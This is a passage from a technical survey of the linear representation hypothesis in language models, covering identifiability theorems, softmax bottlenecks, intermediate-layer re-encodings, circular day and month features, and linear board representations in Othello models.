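Many concepts have no suitable token pairs, but a prompt can ask about them directly. Let s be any text and q the query "Is the text written in English?", and write sq for the text followed by the query. The model's answer is the log-odds of "yes" against "no" after sq. Marconato and colleagues call the query relationally linear if a fixed matrix A_q and a fixed vector a_q satisfy

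λ(sq) = A_q λ(s) + a_q for every s

at least within a chosen subspace that contains the difference Δ = γ("yes") − γ("no"). This adapts a definition that Paccanaro and Hinton introduced in 2001.

Taking the inner product of both sides with Δ gives the log-odds of "yes":

λ(sq)·Δ = λ(s)·(A_qᵀΔ) + a_q·Δ

The right-hand side is a linear probe on λ(s), with weight vector w = A_qᵀΔ. It computes the log-odds of the answer from the context vector before the question is asked. For example, let Δ = (1, 0), let A_q have rows (0, 2) and (1, 0), and let a_q = (−1, 0). The probe then has weights (0, 2) and constant −1. If λ(s) = (0.5, 1.2), the log-odds of "yes" is 2 × 1.2 − 1 = 1.4, so "yes" is about four times as likely as "no".

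The definition also relates the model's answers to questions to its predictions of ordinary continuations. If w is the token difference γ("Rome") − γ("Roma"), the model's log-odds of the English name over the Italian one after s equal its log-odds of "yes" after sq, up to a constant.

A steering vector v changes the answer about English but not the answers about Italian or the symbol "+" if it has a nonzero inner product with the first probe and a zero inner product with the other two. Such a vector exists only if the first probe is not a weighted sum of the others. The condition that Marconato and colleagues state is slightly too weak, because it only rules out the first probe being a multiple of one of the others. The probes (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) satisfy it, but any vector that has a zero inner product with the last two also has a zero inner product with the first.

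Relational linearity can hold trivially. After the instruction "Whatever follows reply with 42", the answer does not depend on the text s, so A_q can be zero. The definition becomes informative when the answer varies with s.

### All or none

According to Theorem 14, if one model is relationally linear for a query, so is every distribution-equivalent model, provided that the chosen answer subspace lies in N and the resulting probes lie in M. The diversity condition guarantees both, because M and N then each fill the whole space.

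Without the second condition, the property can disappear. If the probe reads a coordinate z that has no effect on the next token after s, an equivalent model can store z³ instead. The log-odds of "yes" after sq stay the same, but they are no longer a linear function of the context vector for s. An equivalent model could even place the English texts between two groups of non-English texts, so that no linear probe separates English from non-English.

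| Property | Same d, diversity condition holds | Diversity condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel token differences | all or none | all or none within N |
| Parallel context differences | all or none | all or none within M |
| Relational linearity | all or none | all or none if the answers lie in N and the probes in M |
| Angle between two concept directions | can differ | can differ |

These theorems explain why a linear property recurs across equivalent models once one of them has it. They do not explain why any of them has it, and possibly none does. In the earlier example with "queen" at (1.4, 1), the two gender differences are not parallel, so the model has no gender direction, and neither does any equivalent two-dimensional model, however it was trained. Marconato and colleagues make the same distinction, describing their subject as the ubiquity of linear properties and that of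 Jiang and colleagues as the origins of those properties.

The theorems also require the models to have the same vocabulary, so they cannot be used to compare LLaMA-2 with Gemma-2B. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for the tokens that two vocabularies share.

### More parallelism than the theorem requires

Marconato and colleagues point out that equal predictions do not fully explain the linear properties that researchers widely observe, because equivalent models need not share all of these properties. Without the diversity condition, the theorem guarantees parallel differences only within N. But researchers regularly see parallel differences in principal component analysis plots, which keep the directions in which the vectors vary most. Large distortions in the unused parts would dominate such plots and hide the parallelism, so the unused parts must be small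 in models whose plots show it.

They offer two possible explanations. The chosen dimension may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, which leaves no unused part. Alternatively, the training method or the architecture may favour some of the equivalent models over others.

The gradient of the training loss gives some support to the second explanation. The gradient with respect to a context vector is the average token vector, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, minus the vector of the token that came next. This is a combination of differences between token vectors, so the loss never directly moves a context vector in a direction orthogonal to all of those differences, though updates to the network's shared weights can still do so indirectly. Marconato and colleagues leave the question open.

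### Nearly equal predictions

Separately trained models never assign exactly the same probabilities, so the theorems matter in practice only if nearly equal predictions imply nearly equal structure. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when their context vectors are far from linearly related.

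Their construction rearranges the tokens. A version with four words shows what this can do to a concept direction. Suppose each text all but settles the next word, and its context vector has length 1 and points towards that word's token vector. The two models place the token vectors as follows:

| | "man" | "woman" | "king" | "queen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (0, −10) | (−10, 0) |
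| Model 2 | (10, 0) | (−10, 0) | (0, −10) | (0, 10) |

Both models satisfy the diversity condition and give the right word a probability of 0.9999 after every text. The KL divergence between their predictions is about 0.0005. In Model 1, the steps from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" are both (−10, 10), so gender has a direction. In Model 2, the steps are (−20, 0) and (0, 20), which are perpendicular. No linear map relates the two models' context vectors, because the vectors for "man" and "queen" sum to zero in Model 1 but not in Model 2.

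The models' predictions differ only for unlikely words. After a text whose likely next word is "man", the log-odds of "woman" against "queen" are 10 in Model 1 and −10 in Model 2, but both words have probabilities below 0.0001, so this difference adds almost nothing to the KL divergence. Making the token vectors longer shrinks the divergence further without changing any angle. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, increasing the length from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the linear correlation between the two models' context vectors stayed near zero.

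Ambiguous texts constrain the arrangement more. If a text doesn't specify gender, "man" and "woman" should both be likely. Model 1 can represent this with a context vector such as (1, 1), but Model 2 has no context vector that makes both words more likely than "king" and "queen". The corresponding result about training loss assumes that each input has only one correct label, which is rarely true of text. Nielsen and colleagues argue that the problem can still affect language models because often only a few next tokens are plausible.

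They observed a similar rearrangement in image classifiers with two-dimensional vectors. Truck images lay between those of automobiles and ships after one training run, and between those of automobiles and horses after another. The two classifiers had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, so their predictions were not nearly equal despite their similar performance. Two dimensions also force the classes into an order around a circle, a restriction that does not apply to language models.

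Nielsen and colleagues then define a stricter distance between predictions, which compares the logarithms of the probabilities across texts, after rescaling. The worst token determines the distance, even if that token is very unlikely. If the distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the vectors, which runs from 0 to 1, is at most 2dε. This bound is weak for large models because, with d = 4,096, it is below 1 only if ε is below about 0.00012. Ordinary training also minimises a KL divergence rather than this distance.

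In practice, training often leads to similar vectors anyway. In small classification tasks, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks ended up more similar to each other in both predictions and vectors. Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of networks to match the top and bottom halves of images, and the linear correlation between their vectors rose with more training, more data and larger networks. They also compared the four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. Vectors from different models correlated more strongly in the last layer than in three earlier layers. This agrees with the theorem, which covers only the last layer, but it is not a direct test because the four models differ in dimension and in their predictions.

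A model can also have low loss despite errors in its probabilities, at least in masked prediction, where a model fills in hidden words as BERT does. Cai and Shi (2026), in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, consider data with distinct kinds of text, such as code and prose. If half of the data is code but a model behaves as if 90% were, its odds of code are nine times the correct odds in every context. When the visible words already make the odds a million to one, this error hardly affects the loss.

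Cai and Shi prove that the extra loss is roughly proportional to how uncertain the kind of text remains given the visible words. If training always leaves many words visible, the loss can come exponentially close to its minimum while the proportions remain wrong. Hiding nearly all the words some of the time corrects this. Next-token training avoids this problem when it covers texts from their first word, because its total loss then measures the probability of the whole text. The result concerns probabilities rather than vectors, but it implies that two masked models with near-optimal loss may still make different predictions when little context is visible.

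### Stating which changes count

Both "equal structure" and "similar vectors" depend on which changes of the vectors count as harmless. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao and colleagues argue that every claim about linear representations should state this. A group, here, is a set of changes that can be combined and reversed. Three groups are common:

- Affine changes, meaning any invertible matrix plus a shift, keep parallel lines parallel but can alter angles and lengths.
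- Similarities, meaning rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling, also preserve angles.
- Isometries, which are similarities without scaling, also preserve lengths.

A claim should also name the mathematical object it concerns, the procedure that produces it and the property it asserts. On this view, the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, and evidence for one need not support another. An analysis might find a direction by averaging differences, compare it with others by cosine and then choose a steering strength from its length. The averaging remains valid under any affine map, but the cosine is preserved only under similarities and the length only under isometries. Unless someone shows otherwise, the conclusion of the whole analysis holds only under isometries.

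Yao and colleagues give an example from work by Arditi and colleagues on how chatbots refuse requests. Arditi and colleagues added a vector to the model's internal vectors, which depends on the added vector's length, and also removed the component along it, which depends only on its direction. Both interventions worked, and they presented them as evidence for a single refusal direction, even though the two interventions treat that direction as different kinds of object.

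Researchers are not entirely free to choose the group. If the architecture allows a change that leaves the model's outputs the same, a claim about the model must remain true after that change. For example, attention blocks compare query and key vectors by their inner products. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves the output of standard attention the same but can change the angle between two keys, so that angle is not a property of what the model computes. This change does not affect the residual stream, so it is no objection to measuring angles there.

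A similar change is possible at the last layer of a model with separate input and output vectors. Doubling one learned scale in the final normalisation and halving the same coordinate of every output token vector leaves all logits unchanged but alters the angles between context vectors.

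## Do real text and real models meet the conditions?

The derivations can explain concept directions in real models only if text and training come close to meeting their assumptions. They assume that single tokens express the concepts, that the concepts' effects on log-probabilities are additive, that the model has learned the right probabilities, and that d dimensions are enough to represent those probabilities.

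### Concepts without token pairs

Truthfulness and sentiment usually depend on a whole sentence or passage. Even when a concept has token pairs, they may capture only part of it. Lee and colleagues point out that researchers who use pairs such as "king" and "queen" and researchers who study gender bias in sentences about nurses both claim to study gender but examine different features.

Nguyen and Leng avoid token pairs in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. They use pairs of prompts, such as a question with a correct answer and the same question with an incorrect one, and subtract one internal vector from the other. They assume that these differences, scaled to length 1, scatter symmetrically around the concept's direction. Their model of the scatter is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve on the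 surface of a sphere. If u₁, …, u_k are the scaled differences, the log-likelihood of a candidate direction μ is

κ μ·(u₁ + … + u_k) + constant

where κ measures how tightly the differences cluster. This is highest when μ points along the sum, so the method scales every difference to length 1 and adds them up. The widely used mean-difference method skips the scaling, which gives long differences more weight.

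With six example questions, this direction gave the right answer to 59.7% of TruthfulQA questions in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model, compared with 31.0% when the model answered directly. A direction from principal component analysis scored 58.2%, so most of the gain came from reading the internal vectors rather than from the new formula. The directions were also nearly the same as those from mean differences. Measuring lengths with the covariance of the token vectors changed little, because LLaMA-2's token vectors vary by similar amounts in most directions.

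Nguyen and Leng define a concept as a direction, and their formula gives a direction for almost any set of differences, however scattered. The method therefore makes steering and probing possible for more concepts. It does not extend the derivation to them, because it no longer uses log-odds, which were the reason to expect a shared direction.

### Do the effects of concepts add up?

Computing θab, the interaction between royalty and gender, requires only four next-token log-probabilities for each text. A direct test would compute it for many sets of four tokens over a large body of text. The closest available studies measure related quantities instead.

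*The Illusion of Control* (2026) examined vectors that an encoder computes from texts with attributes such as "negative" and "Mexican". An additive model, in which each attribute contributes a fixed vector, explained 31.7% of the variance with GPT-2, 38.3% with GPT-2 Medium and 47.6% with the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2. The paper attributes the rest to the encoder, because dependence between the attribute labels in the dataset could not account for it. But attributes can interact within individual texts even when their labels are independent across the dataset.

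*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how models adapt to cues about a user's identity, such as race and gender. Two cues together shifted the responses by 28 to 38% less than the sum of their separate shifts. A stricter test, which has the same form as θab, takes the result with both cues, subtracts the results with each cue alone, and adds the result with neither. This quantity was close to zero. The two findings are compatible if the first measure records only the size of a shift. For example, adding two perpendicular shifts of length 1 gives a shift of length 1.41, which is 29% less than the sum of their lengths.

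*Model Hypnosis* (2026) also found that cues in a prompt have largely additive effects on an output logit. *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled* (2023) found that only a few groups of input words interacted noticeably. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) found that two input tokens interact more weakly the farther apart they are.

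These results are about how parts of the input combine, whereas the log-odds argument is about concepts in the output. Two cues could add exactly in the logit of "queen" and in the logit of "woman", yet shift "queen" against "king" and "woman" against "man" by unrelated amounts. Evidence that cues add therefore can't replace a measurement of θab.

### Days and months

Some concepts cannot have a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for such concepts. They grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions and plotted the vectors each group could reconstruct. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle in one group's plot, and the months did the same in another's.

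As with the circle of months in word vectors, no single direction leads from each day to the next. The seven steps return to Monday, so they add up to zero, which positive multiples of a nonzero vector cannot do. The log-odds of successive days also add up to zero:

log p(Tuesday)/p(Monday) + log p(Wednesday)/p(Tuesday) + … + log p(Monday)/p(Sunday) = 0

The seven log-odds sum to zero because each probability appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator. If the log-odds also kept fixed positive proportions, each would have to be zero in every context, so the model would always assign all seven days the same probability.

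A circle can still be linear in a wider sense. If the days lie at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), and moving one day ahead rotates a point by 51.4 degrees. This rotation multiplies the point by a fixed matrix with rows (0.62, −0.78) and (0.78, 0.62), so "one day later" is a linear map, although it does not add a fixed vector. A linear probe with two outputs can read both coordinates of the circle from the model's vector. A probe with one output can detect a single day, since the inner product with (1, 0) is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day. Engels and colleagues call these features linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear only in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension.

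They also tested whether models use the circles. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems and Llama 3 8B solved 29. The researchers trained a two-output probe and used it to move the vector at the word "Monday" to another day's point on the circle, setting the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. GPT-2 has the same kind of circle but solved only 8 problems, so a circle can form in a model that does this arithmetic poorly.

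Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved a day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees along the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving a vector halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far off the circle, along the difference between late and early times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. The log-odds argument does not depend on this dispute, because the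 names of the days are separate tokens.

The same study contains one of the more direct measurements of additivity. Gupta and colleagues took 16-token excerpts of web text that ended in the name of a day and replaced that name with each of the other six. In the plane of the circle, vectors for the same day in different excerpts typically lay 0.65 circle radii from their mean. After they subtracted each excerpt's average over the seven days, this distance fell to 0.23 radii. Since variance is the square of this distance, about seven-eighths of the variance came from a shift shared by all seven days in an excerpt. The effects of the day and the preceding text are therefore nearly additive in this plane, though the measurement is of vectors inside the network, not next-token probabilities.

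Regular co-occurrence statistics can produce either a direction or a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) proves that when the co-occurrence statistics of a family of words have a certain symmetry, that symmetry determines which shapes their word vectors can form. The twelve-step cycle of the months gives a circle. A concept with two interchangeable values needs only one coordinate that changes sign, which is a concept direction. For historical years, which do not repeat, Karkada and colleagues derive an open, rippled curve. A linear probe can still read the year from this curve, because a sum of the ripples can approximate a straight line. A successful probe therefore does not show that moving one year later shifts the vector in the same way for every year.

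### How often training text must mention a fact

A model needs enough data to learn the right log-odds. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compares linear structure with word counts for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and for two sizes of OLMo, a model family with public training text. It covers 24 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city.

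For each relation, they approximated the network's computation with a single formula,

o ≈ Ws + b

where s is the subject's vector at a middle layer and o is the last-layer vector that predicts the object. They computed W and b from the network's derivatives at eight examples. To test the formula, they used it to edit the vector for "Miles Davis", for example, so that the model should predict "guitar" instead of "trumpet" as his instrument. The share of successful edits is the relation's causality score.

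The score correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and objects appeared in the same training sequence. The average score exceeded 90% once a relation's subject–object pairs had co-occurred an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B. In the OLMo models, relations that passed the threshold early in training already had high scores then, so the count mattered more than the stage of training. With only three models, the effect of model size remains uncertain.

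The relation between stars and their constellations was an exception to the usual link between accuracy and linearity. OLMo 7B answered 84% of these questions correctly, but the causality score was only 44%. The star and constellation pairs had co-occurred about 21 times on average. A model can thus rank the right answer first without one linear map for the whole relation. This does not contradict the log-odds argument, which requires accurate probability ratios, not just the right top answer.

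Merullo and colleagues used the link in reverse, to estimate how often an object appeared in the training text from how linear its relation was. They trained a statistical model on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten for 65% of objects, compared with 42% for a version that used the language model's answer probabilities and accuracy.

Merullo and colleagues connect their findings to the matching log-odds of Jiang and colleagues, but they did not measure log-odds. Their formula allows a full matrix W, so the score can be high even when the steps from countries to their largest cities are not parallel. Lee and colleagues note that the correlation may not be causal. Frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how many objects they have or how regular they are. Changing the frequency of one relation while holding the rest of the training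 text fixed could test whether frequency is the cause.

### The softmax bottleneck

A model could not learn every possible set of probabilities even with unlimited data. Its logits form a table with a row for every text and a column for every token. Each entry is λ(x)·γ(y), so the table is the product of a matrix with d columns and a matrix with d rows. Its rank, the number of independent patterns needed to build it, is at most d. In Qwen 3 8B, the scores of 151,936 tokens are built from at most 4,096 patterns. Yang and colleagues named this limit the softmax bottleneck in 2017.

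For example, if d = 1 and three tokens are at 0, 1 and 2, a positive context value makes the token at 2 the most likely, and a negative value makes the token at 0 the most likely. The limit prevents any context from making the token at 1 more likely than both others, even though it might be the most likely next token in some texts.

The bottleneck does not produce concept directions by itself. For example, the four tokens with "queen" at (1.4, 1) fit in two dimensions but have no gender direction. But concepts without interactions need very few dimensions, so a model can represent them even when it has few to use. As in word vectors, a shortage of dimensions can also remove noise and keep the patterns that many words share. It can also remove a weak concept and keep a strong interaction, as in the earlier example with three attributes.

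Low rank also makes the exact theorems harder to apply. Let r be the rank of the true table of log-odds in text. A model can match that table only if d is at least r. A result by Marconato and colleagues implies that a model that matches it uses exactly r dimensions, so the diversity condition holds only if d equals r. If d is larger, some directions have no effect on predictions, and the log-odds cannot force token differences to be parallel in those directions. If d is smaller, the model may use every dimension but cannot have the right probabilities. Because only one value of d allows both exact probabilities and full diversity, real models can at best approximate them.

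### Low rank over longer continuations

The bottleneck concerns one token at a time, but Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a similar low-rank pattern over longer stretches of text. Each row of their table is an opening text h, and each column pairs a continuation f with a possible next token z. The entry is the logit of z after h followed by f, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. They used up to 10,000 openings and as many continuations, mostly with the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation.

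To measure the rank, they computed the table's singular values, which give the strengths of its independent patterns. The i-th largest was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α slightly above 1/2 in most models and about 0.536 in OLMo 7B. The sum of the squared singular values stays finite only if α is above 1/2. In that case, a fixed number of patterns can approximate the table to a given accuracy, however large it becomes.

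The required number of patterns may still be huge. If the power law with α = 0.536 continued indefinitely, halving the squared error would eventually require about 15,000 times as many patterns. "Low rank" here means that the required number stops growing as the table grows, and it need not be close to the number of concepts a person could list.

This structure does not follow from the softmax bottleneck, since an untrained OLMo 1B has the same d as the trained one but an α of only about 0.374. The low rank appeared early in training. The patterns also carried over to nonsense text. When Golowich and colleagues shuffled the tokens of the continuations, weighted sums of openings that had nearly cancelled with real continuations still tended to cancel.

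Low rank over continuations would help extend the log-odds argument to concepts that take many tokens to express. Low rank means the log-probability of a whole continuation is approximately φ(h)·ψ(f), where the vector φ(h) represents the opening and ψ(f) the continuation. The log-odds of two continuations is then approximately linear in φ(h), just as the log-odds of two tokens is linear in λ(x). If pairs of continuations that differ only in sentiment had log-odds that were proportional across openings, their ψ differences would be approximately parallel, provided that the openings vary enough.

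Golowich and colleagues also prove that a language model has exactly low rank in this sense if and only if a simple recurrent model can reproduce it. The recurrent model keeps a vector as its state, multiplies it by a matrix that depends on each new token and its position in the text, and applies a softmax to predict the next token. Adding the same question to texts of equal length therefore multiplies each text's state by the same matrix, so the log-odds of "yes" against "no" after the question are a linear function of the state before it. Every concept that a yes-or-no question can elicit, including truthfulness, would have a linear probe on that state. In a transformer, this state need not be λ(x), because λ(x) only has to contain the information needed to predict the next token. The theorem does not show where in the network the state would be.

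## Why the derivations stop at the last layer

All the derivations start from the inner product λ(x)·γ(y). A vector at an intermediate layer affects the probabilities only through further nonlinear layers, so the same algebra does not apply to it.

### The step that fails

Let h(x) be the residual stream after some intermediate layer, and let F be the function that the remaining layers compute, so that λ(x) = F(h(x)). The log-odds of two tokens whose vectors differ by Δ is then

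F(h(x))·Δ

If F multiplied h(x) by a fixed matrix B, this would equal h(x)·BᵀΔ, and the earlier arguments would also work at the intermediate layer, with BᵀΔ in place of Δ. But every layer contains nonlinear steps: the normalisation, the softmax inside attention, and the function that the feed-forward block applies to each number.

The proof for fixed log-odds still gives parallel token differences, but it places no restriction on how the vectors h(x) are arranged. A concept with a single context direction in λ(x) also need not have one in h(x). Even if every change from a male to a female text moves λ(x) in one direction, the corresponding changes in h(x) can point in many directions.

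Steering with any vector at the last layer shifts a pair's log-odds equally in every text. Adding a vector v to an intermediate layer's representation h(x) shifts the log-odds by F(h(x) + v)·Δ − F(h(x))·Δ, which can vary from text to text. A steady effect across texts is therefore informative at an intermediate layer but not at the last layer, where it is guaranteed.

The results on equal predictions have the same limit, because Marconato and colleagues allow any function from texts to context vectors and do not model its layers. The gradient-descent theorems of Jiang and colleagues cover training as well as predictions, but they also leave out the network that computes the context vectors.

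In their 2024 paper, Park and colleagues write that they do not address "the activations of intermediate layers". In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues call the effect of the softmax's geometry on these layers "an important direction for future research", and note that people often steer models there in practice. Liu and colleagues write that some linear structure found in intermediate layers may weaken or change before the output.

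### Re-encoding a layer

A stronger argument shows that no derivation from predictions alone could prove that intermediate layers have linear concept directions. Suppose we change one layer to output r(h) instead of h, where r is any invertible function, and change the next layer to apply r⁻¹ first. The second change cancels the first, so λ(x) and all probabilities stay the same. But if r is nonlinear, a concept that had a direction in h may have none in r(h).

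For example, the four-token model has "man" at (0, 0), "woman" at (0, 1), "king" at (1, 0) and "queen" at (1, 1). Suppose an intermediate layer already holds the final context vector and the later layers just copy it. The first coordinate is then the log-odds of royal against common, and the second is the log-odds of female against male. Now let r rotate each point anticlockwise around the origin by 90 degrees times the square of its distance from the origin. The distance does not change, so the next layer can compute the angle and rotate the point back.

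| The text favours | Original layer | Re-encoded layer | λ(x) in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither concept | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| royal | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| female | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| royal and female | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |

In the original layer, adding royalty always means adding (1, 0). In the re-encoded layer, it means adding (0, 1) to the neutral text but the opposite, (0, −1), to the female text. A linear probe for royalty fails too. The two royal points, (0, 1) and (−1, −1), have the same midpoint, (−0.5, 0), as the two non-royal points, so no straight line can separate the two pairs.

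Steering in the re-encoded layer gives the wrong word. Adding the neutral text's royalty step, (0, 1), to the female text gives (−1, 1). The next layer rotates this back to (1, −1), which makes "king" the most likely word. In the original layer, the corresponding step gives (1, 1), which makes "queen" the most likely word.

The same function bends lines into curves. In the original layer, texts with increasingly strong evidence of royalty lie on a straight line, at (0.5, 0), (1, 0), (1.5, 0) and so on. After re-encoding they lie on a spiral, because r rotates these three points by 22.5, 90 and 202.5 degrees. The next layer maps the spiral back to a straight line.

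This cannot be done to λ(x) itself, because only the inner product with the token vectors comes after it, and new token vectors can compensate for a linear change but not a spiral one.

The original model and the re-encoded model give the same log-odds in every text, so any premise about next-token probabilities is true of both or of neither. But only one of them has a royalty direction at the intermediate layer, so no such premise can prove that the direction exists there.

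### What a transformer can undo

One reply is that the argument lets the next layer compute any function, while a transformer layer has a fixed form. An attention block multiplies its normalised input by matrices to get its queries, keys and values. If the previous layer's output were a spiral, attention would have to work on the spiral before the feed-forward block could straighten it. Each block also adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing the stream, so to undo r, a block would have to output r⁻¹(h) − h accurately for every vector h, in addition to its usual computation.

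This rules out many re-encodings but not all. For the four texts in the table, a feed-forward block needs only two neurons to recover royalty. The second coordinate is 1 or −1 for the royal texts and 0 for the others. One neuron can output the coordinate when it is positive, and the other can output its absolute value when it is negative, so their sum is 1 for the royal texts and 0 for the others. A transformer could therefore use a nonlinear code for some concepts. If trained models mostly use linear codes, training must be part of the reason.

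*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows how training can select among hidden representations that produce the same function, using two-layer networks with no nonlinear steps. A network with one hidden unit can compute y = 4x with weights 1 and 4, so that the hidden value is x, or with weights 2 and 2, so that it is 2x. If training also favours small weights, it selects the second solution, because the squared weights add up to 8 instead of 17. Only the sign remains undetermined, since −2 and −2 work equally well. The paper proves that in larger networks, minimum-norm constraints of this kind determine the hidden vectors up to rotations and reflections. But every re-encoding in these networks is linear, so the result does not explain why a nonlinear network would avoid spirals.

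Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, prove a result for nonlinear networks. They consider models that training has brought to the best possible loss and whose outputs are the same in every training run. If the layers after h stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the vectors h in two such models match up to a rigid map (rotations, reflections and shifts) and an error proportional to

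√(2L + L²)

This is because a re-encoding between the two models must then also nearly preserve distances, which makes it nearly rigid. The spiral does not preserve distances closely enough, since it stretches some small distances by a factor of 3.4 at points one unit from the origin.

The error grows quickly with L. A distortion of 1% gives a factor of 0.14, and 10% gives 0.46. Nelson and colleagues say that the condition is hard to test, though several common training techniques push networks towards it. It seems doubtful that language models meet the condition, because later layers often have to bring distant vectors together. For example, two texts on different subjects that both end in "the United States of" need nearly the same prediction. Even where the condition holds, the theorem explains only why models share a structure, as do the theorems for the last layer.

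### When any map is allowed

The freedom to re-encode also affects experiments that test whether a hidden layer stores some variable. In one type, researchers apply an invertible map to the layer's vector, replace part of the result with the corresponding part computed from another text, reverse the map and run the remaining layers. If the output changes as it would under a proposed algorithm, they conclude that the layer stores the algorithm's variable. Most such studies use linear maps.

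*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, any algorithm can pass the test. Under fairly weak conditions, some invertible map aligns the algorithm with any network that solves the same task. One condition is that no layer loses information about the input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformer language models meet this condition, and reports billions of tests on six models that found no two inputs with the same vector. Some function can therefore recover any property of the text from the hidden vectors, so the important question is in what form the model stores that property.

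Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores one variable, the order in which the names appear. A sufficiently complex nonlinear map matched the model to this algorithm perfectly, even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer nonlinear map gave a nearly perfect match throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. With linear maps, the match followed the model's performance much more closely and became nearly perfect only at the end of training.

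This suggests that training moves the variable into a form that linear maps can use. Sutter and colleagues lean towards this reading but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves. The theorem also does not guarantee that a map will work on new inputs. The nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences contained names absent from their training data, so testing generalisation is a useful further check.

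### Board states that no token names

Some features inside networks are represented linearly even though no next token expresses them. The best-studied case comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 tiles. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer (d = 512) on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each tile except the four that are filled at the start. The model received only lists of moves, never the rules or the board, yet its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases. Memorization does not explain this accuracy, because a model trained without any of the games that start with one particular move,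 out of the four possible, still had an error rate of 0.02% on the full range of games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, only slightly better than the 27% for probes on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes reached an error rate of 1.7%. They also edited the hidden vectors until the nonlinear probe gave a different state for one tile. The model's predicted moves then differed from the legal moves on the edited board by 0.12 moves on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. They concluded that the model uses a nonlinear representation of the board.

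Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation in the same network by relabelling each tile as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player about to move. With these labels, the accuracy of linear probes rose from 90.9% in the earliest layer to 99.6% in a late one. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for a tile to the residual stream at every layer also worked as an edit, leaving an average of 0.10 errors.

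The geometry explains why the first probes failed. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. If ownership and turn each add a fixed vector, the four combinations form a parallelogram with the black cases at two opposite corners and the white cases at the other two. Both pairs have the same midpoint, as in the spiral example, so no linear probe can separate black from white.

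The log-odds argument cannot explain the ownership directions. The tokens name moves, and no two moves differ only in who owns the disc on D3. Ownership also has no consistent effect on the odds of a move. Suppose C3 is empty and D3 holds an opponent's disc. If we consider only this row, a move to C3 is legal when E3 holds the player's own disc and illegal when E3 is empty. Changing the owner of the disc on D3 makes the move illegal in the first case and has no effect in the second.

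The board is also harder to decode at the end of the network. The error of Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes rose from 1.7% after the seventh layer to 4.6% after the eighth. This is consistent with the task, which requires the context vector to encode only which moves are legal.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) later found that linear probes could read the board even in a one-layer model, and that they worked better in the deeper layers of larger models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports further evidence that they learn the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the model first updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves.

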